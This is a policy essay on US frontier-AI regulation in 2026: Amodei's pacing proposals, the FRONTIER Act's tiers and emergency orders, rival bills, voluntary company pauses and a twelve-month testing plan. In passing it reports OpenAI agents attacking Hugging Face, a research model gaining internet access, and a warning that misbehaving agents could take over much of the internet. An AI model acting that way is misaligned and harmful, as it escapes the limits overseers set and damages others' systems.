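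4. Does it punish honesty? GovAI reports that under Anthropic's earlier policy, admitting that a model had a dangerous capability could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it. A first step with that flaw can hide the evidence needed for the next one.
5. Can the advocate keep asking for more? If the deal requires them to say publicly that the law solves the problem, the price may be too high.
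6. When will they decide that it hasn't worked? They should choose a date and a sign of progress in advance, such as a stricter bill with a committed sponsor within a year.

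## Moving to binding oversight when time is short

An advocate who waits a year for a modest law to lead to a stricter one may want much more by then. Anthropic, for example, backed disclosure laws in 2025, and by the end of November 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, was asking Congress to limit how fast AI develops.

### How Amodei's demands grew

| Date | What Amodei asked for | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
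| 2025 | Disclosure of safety procedures, test results and serious incidents | Nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and few policymakers would have accepted more |
| June 2026 | Mandatory testing, and a government power to block or reverse a release | Claude Mythos Preview had shown that models could threaten banks and infrastructure |
| September 2026 | Evaluators inside companies, limits on pace among democracies, and talks with authoritarian governments | AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
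| November 2026 | A federal law with five elements, including a wait before a new model helps build the next | Faster progress had made the choice between speed and caution more pressing |

In June, Amodei wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. The most powerful AI systems might later resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules. But Amodei thought it was too early to design those rules, just as it had been too early to design mandatory tests in 2024.

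Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Amodei considered current models capable enough for this research and thought an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk.

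Anthropic had expected disclosure to show legislators which risks to target. But companies themselves announced the two events that Amodei cites most, and OpenAI had no legal duty to report the attack on Hugging Face. The disclosure laws therefore seem to have had little influence on when Amodei moved to the next demand.

The sequence also shows how quickly a bill can fall behind what its supporters want. Amodei's June proposal would have let the government block a model's release. The November proposal would also let it block training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began. A bill based on the June essay would have had the wrong scope before a committee finished drafting it.

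### The five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five parts:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also disclose serious incidents involving the model.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined procedure.
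3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the same access as employees would judge whether a company's safety practices were adequate and check that they worked as described.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

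Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei prefers blocking models to limiting computing power because blocking rewards companies for making their technology safer. Amodei suggests that Congress could let CAISSI, the federal testing centre, decide when a pause is warranted.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the first three principles but would rather limit computing power. Lifland points out that the science of risk assessment is so weak that officials would have to make contested judgments to block a model. A limit on computing power doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe, so a regulator could apply it sooner. But it slows harmless research as well as dangerous research, and companies can partly escape it by finding more efficient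 methods.

Amodei also wants the law to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with its rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but adds that liability alone isn't enough because companies' incentives don't match the public's. Liability is especially useful when Congress legislates in a hurry, since courts can still deal with careless conduct that the drafters forgot to cover.

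### Anthropic's interests and its critics

The November essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It also announced that the company was delaying the training of its next model. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so the delay didn't hurt its share price, at least that day.

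Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Anthropic could benefit in at least two ways. It already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would burden its rivals more than Anthropic. A law would also stop those rivals from catching up while Anthropic waits.

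The software engineer Robert O'Callahan had answered a similar charge in July, after signing an open letter about slowing AI development. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says the signers he knows are sincere and suspects that some critics find the alternative too disturbing to accept. Their sincerity only partly answers the charge, because people can sincerely support a rule that also helps their employer.

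The text of a bill is better evidence than anyone's motives. A 60-to-90-day wait would hurt Anthropic if it applied only to models that advance the industry's frontier, because Anthropic often has one of the strongest models. If it applied to every model that outperformed its developer's previous one, rivals trying to catch up would have to wait as well. Lawmakers can also compare Amodei's essays with the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which Hashim judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

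Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver should stop, but in Häggström's view Amodei offers to slow to 85. Mowshowitz objects to the idea of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays near the lead so that rivals copy its safety practices. Staying near the lead also pushes those rivals to build more powerful models.

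Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the United States could risk.

The main disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, which is much longer than the American lead over China, so no domestic slowdown could be enough on its own. Even the extra year or two that Amodei mentioned in September is longer than that lead, since the Institute for Progress thinks Chinese models are eight months behind. Amodei also wants tighter control of chip exports and some coordination with China. Without one or both, a domestic law could probably provide only part of the time he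 wants.

### What the rival bills would do

The most detailed public text is the July version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
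| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

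The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks and for licensing verifiers. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks and hire auditors within a year. The strictest regular check would take much longer, because a very large developer gets a year to hire a verifier after the department licenses the first one with room for a client. If licensing takes three months after the rules are ready, the latest date for the first report is

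6 + 3 + 12 + 6 = 27 months

after the bill becomes law. The last six months are the longest a verifier may take between reports. If AI time horizons double every four months, they would double almost seven times before that report arrived. The bill also sets no deadline for licensing the first verifier. If no organisation qualifies, the duty never begins.

The emergency power would start much sooner. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition of a catastrophic risk has the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. Before making that finding, the Secretary would have to consult an Under Secretary for AI Security, but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. Someone would have to fill that post before the Secretary could use the power.

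Three other proposals show the range of choices:

| Proposal | What it would do | When it would start | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies, allow emergency halts and set limits on pace | Halts almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months | The government can hire enough experts in 18 months |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025) | Bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they take part in a federal testing programme | The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme | The department can build useful tests that quickly |
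| Senator Bernie Sanders's pause | Stop building new AI data centres, which Sanders called for in December 2025 | At once, if Congress agreed | Companies won't simply build abroad, and someone can decide when to end it |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill fits Amodei's June position fairly well, although senators proposed it nine months earlier. Its main weakness is the 90-day deadline. A department can start a programme in that time by reassigning staff, but it could hardly produce tests reliable enough to decide which models may go on sale. Halting new data centres is simpler to enforce because it needs no tests, but companies could still train more capable models with the computing power they already have.

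Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also proposed a framework for frontier AI. She is in line to chair the committee in January, which may matter more than how complete her framework is, because the chair can decide which bill gets a hearing and which text members start from.

### After the elections

None of these proposals was law by the November 2026 elections. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that sponsors introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July and the House referred it to two committees the same day, with no further action recorded by September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it, though they can reuse the text.

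Democrats will control both houses. Johnson reports that their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, so it has a better claim to bipartisan support than most bills. President Trump can still veto whatever passes, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. In June the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

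Amodei may have limited influence on the result. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) reports that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Supporters of a bill may therefore do better to present it as Obernolte and Trahan's work than as Anthropic's plan.

### Merging or skipping steps

Congress could skip California's disclosure-only stage. The FRONTIER Act would merge the stages by putting disclosure, audits and emergency orders into one vote. This saves two or three rounds of legislation, but one veto would then stop all of them. Governments also have several procedures for acting faster:

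| Shortcut | Cost in legitimacy | Cost in drafting | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency clause, which brings a law into force at once | Low, because legislators still vote, often by a larger majority | Companies and officials have little time to find mistakes | Low, unless the law itself gives wide powers |
| Executive order | Higher, because no legislature votes and the next leader can revoke it | Officials can write it quickly but only within existing law | Moderate, since one person chooses the targets |
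| Budget bill | Higher, because legislators may accept a rule they dislike to keep the money | Sponsors may have to leave out important duties to fit the procedure | Low to moderate |
| Emergency power | High if officials use it often or keep their reasons secret | Broad wording leaves a lot to the official | High |
| Voluntary adoption | Low at first, but the public has no say in the terms | Companies can test a rule before it binds anyone | Low for the state, but companies may choose easy terms |

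Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, but a law with an urgency clause takes effect when the governor signs it. The clause requires a two-thirds vote in each house. If the governor signed AB 1 in September 2027, an urgency clause would bring it into effect only about three months sooner, and the state would still need the evaluators.

Executive orders work best for things a government can already do. Mollenkamp reports for CQ Roll Call that just before the Great American AI Act draft appeared in June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Agencies could use these reviews for practice before Congress made them compulsory. The order couldn't give agencies new power to block a model, and a president who loses interest can end the reviews.

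Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate in the US Senate, but a budget bill can pass with a simple majority under a special procedure. Senate rules largely confine such a bill to taxes and spending, so it could pay for test facilities and experts but probably couldn't create a licensing system. Because money and staff take so long to become useful, a bill that only provides funding could still save more time than an urgency clause.

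Laws passed in an emergency can outlast it. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Lawmakers set 16 of its provisions to expire, but in 2006 they made 14 permanent. Expiry dates on emergency AI powers would help only if legislators reconsidered the powers when the dates arrived.

### Limits on an emergency order

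The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, before anyone had completed a technical assessment. As a safeguard, the company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could act before then if the danger was too close to wait.

A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. That order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

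The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish the final ones. But until a final order replaced a provisional one, the company could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore stop a company for 45 days, slightly longer than the six weeks Anthropic chose to delay its next model. That would be a heavy burden on the company, though small compared with the harms the power is meant to prevent.

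The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the same grounds under a different law. Had it been in force in June, the government could not have improvised by using export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 if its reason was imminent catastrophe. Companies would know which procedure applied. However, if the Commerce Secretary refused to act, nobody else in the federal government could.

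### Slowing the technology

Governments can also try to close the gap by slowing AI down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it, and the company endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asked for the ability to slow down, so people could sign it without agreeing on when to do so.

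The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down, even with little time to set up the rules. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group has also proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. A simple limit probably wouldn't need years of preparation, but checking that companies obey it is harder, and any other countries that joined would need to be able to check too.

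Companies have slowed down voluntarily. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Both pauses were short, but in the second OpenAI had a specific fault to repair. The halt system is also useful to a regulator, because a company that has one can obey an emergency order almost at once.

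Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no incident caused the delay. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits its developers' intentions. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months. As an experiment, when a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models.

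Lifland estimated how much time each measure would gain:

| Measure | Assumptions | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Anthropic's other research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period when AI rapidly improves itself | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
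| 60-to-90-day wait | The rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

Two or three days is only about 6% of the six weeks, probably because Anthropic's researchers keep working, so the January model will start from better methods than a November model would have. The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger effect, because it applies again with each new model and keeps that model out of the research. Limiting how companies use their best models therefore seems to slow progress more than a later start date does.

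The model behind these figures has wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low, while the estimate for the longer wait is generous because it assumes that even small improvements trigger the rule. The AI Futures Project also wants much stronger measures, so low estimates for Anthropic's voluntary measures suit its argument. But the project's estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait is high enough that it supports the proposal, which makes a simple bias against Amodei less likely.

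Häggström calculates a rough upper limit on the time gained from the 14-day wait. If six generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a loss of control, and nothing improves during the waits, the total gain is 6 × 14 = 84 days. The actual gain would be smaller because research would continue with older models. This may explain why Lifland gets only two to four weeks, although the two calculations end at different points.

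The training delay can be worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days, because six weeks of better security could stop someone from stealing the next model. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes its commercial cost, but it is a poor measure of how much extra time legislators get.

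A compulsory waiting period also has no effect until it becomes law, so if Congress takes a year to adopt one, AI develops without it for that year. Starting work on test standards while Congress debates, as in the earlier schedule, can save 12 months and doesn't depend on any company slowing down. The two approaches work well together because the waiting period gives regulators more time once the testing system exists.

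### A twelve-month plan

Suppose the new Congress wants compulsory tests of frontier models by January 2028. The plan below starts in January 2027 and reuses the text of existing bills. The durations are optimistic and invented for illustration.

| Step | Months | What it can run alongside | Can leaders hurry it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the law | 0–6 | Hiring, test design and voluntary access | Partly. They can schedule votes but can't create a majority |
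| Move officials into testing and hire more | 0–12 | Everything | Partly. New staff need background checks and time to learn |
| Design tests and try them on volunteers' models | 0–9 | The debate and the interim rule | Hardly. Trials with people can take weeks, and bad tests need repeating |
| Place evaluators in companies and begin waiting periods voluntarily | 0–6 | The debate | Yes, if companies agree |
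| Write an interim rule | 6–9 | The end of test design | Yes, if the law lets officials take public comments afterwards |
| Run the first compulsory tests | 9–12 | Further hiring | No. Evaluators need time with each model |
| Begin routine blocking decisions | From 12 | Later rounds of tests | No. They depend on the results |

Emergency orders would become available when the law passed in month 6. The total depends on two chains of work, since the compulsory tests need both a rule and a working test:

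max(6 + 3, 9) + 3 = 12 months

The plan fits into 12 months partly by postponing some steps. Government evaluators would do the first tests, so accrediting private ones could wait. The interim rule would take effect before public comment, whereas the rules in the July FRONTIER Act would go through the usual procedure within 180 days. To limit the damage from mistakes, Congress could make the interim rule expire after 18 months unless the agency replaced it with a rule that had gone through public comment.

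Several companies could begin before the vote. Johnson reports that Anthropic has already embedded METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. If a few companies opened their models in January, officials could find faulty tests before anyone's right to release a product depended on them. Legislators would also learn which companies refused access while it was voluntary.

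The plan has no spare time. If the law passed three months late, or test design took three months longer than expected, the first tests would finish in month 15. If both happened, the tests would still finish in month 15, because the delays would overlap. But a veto that Congress couldn't override would stop the compulsory part altogether.

Suppose the law and the test design each have a 50% chance of finishing on time, and the interim rule and the first tests each have an 80% chance. If these are independent, the chance that all four finish on time is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 16%. A government should therefore decide in advance what will protect the public if the plan runs late.

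Even if the plan succeeded, it would miss June 2027, the earlier of the two estimated dates for AI models that can do month-long software tasks. The emergency power would take effect in July 2027, and the first compulsory tests would finish around January 2028, the later date. In the six months between, the Commerce Secretary would depend on voluntary access and trial tests to decide whether an emergency existed.

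If money or staff run short, the government should postpone routine blocking decisions before it postpones testing. An official with test results and an emergency power can act on a clear danger even if the regular system isn't ready.
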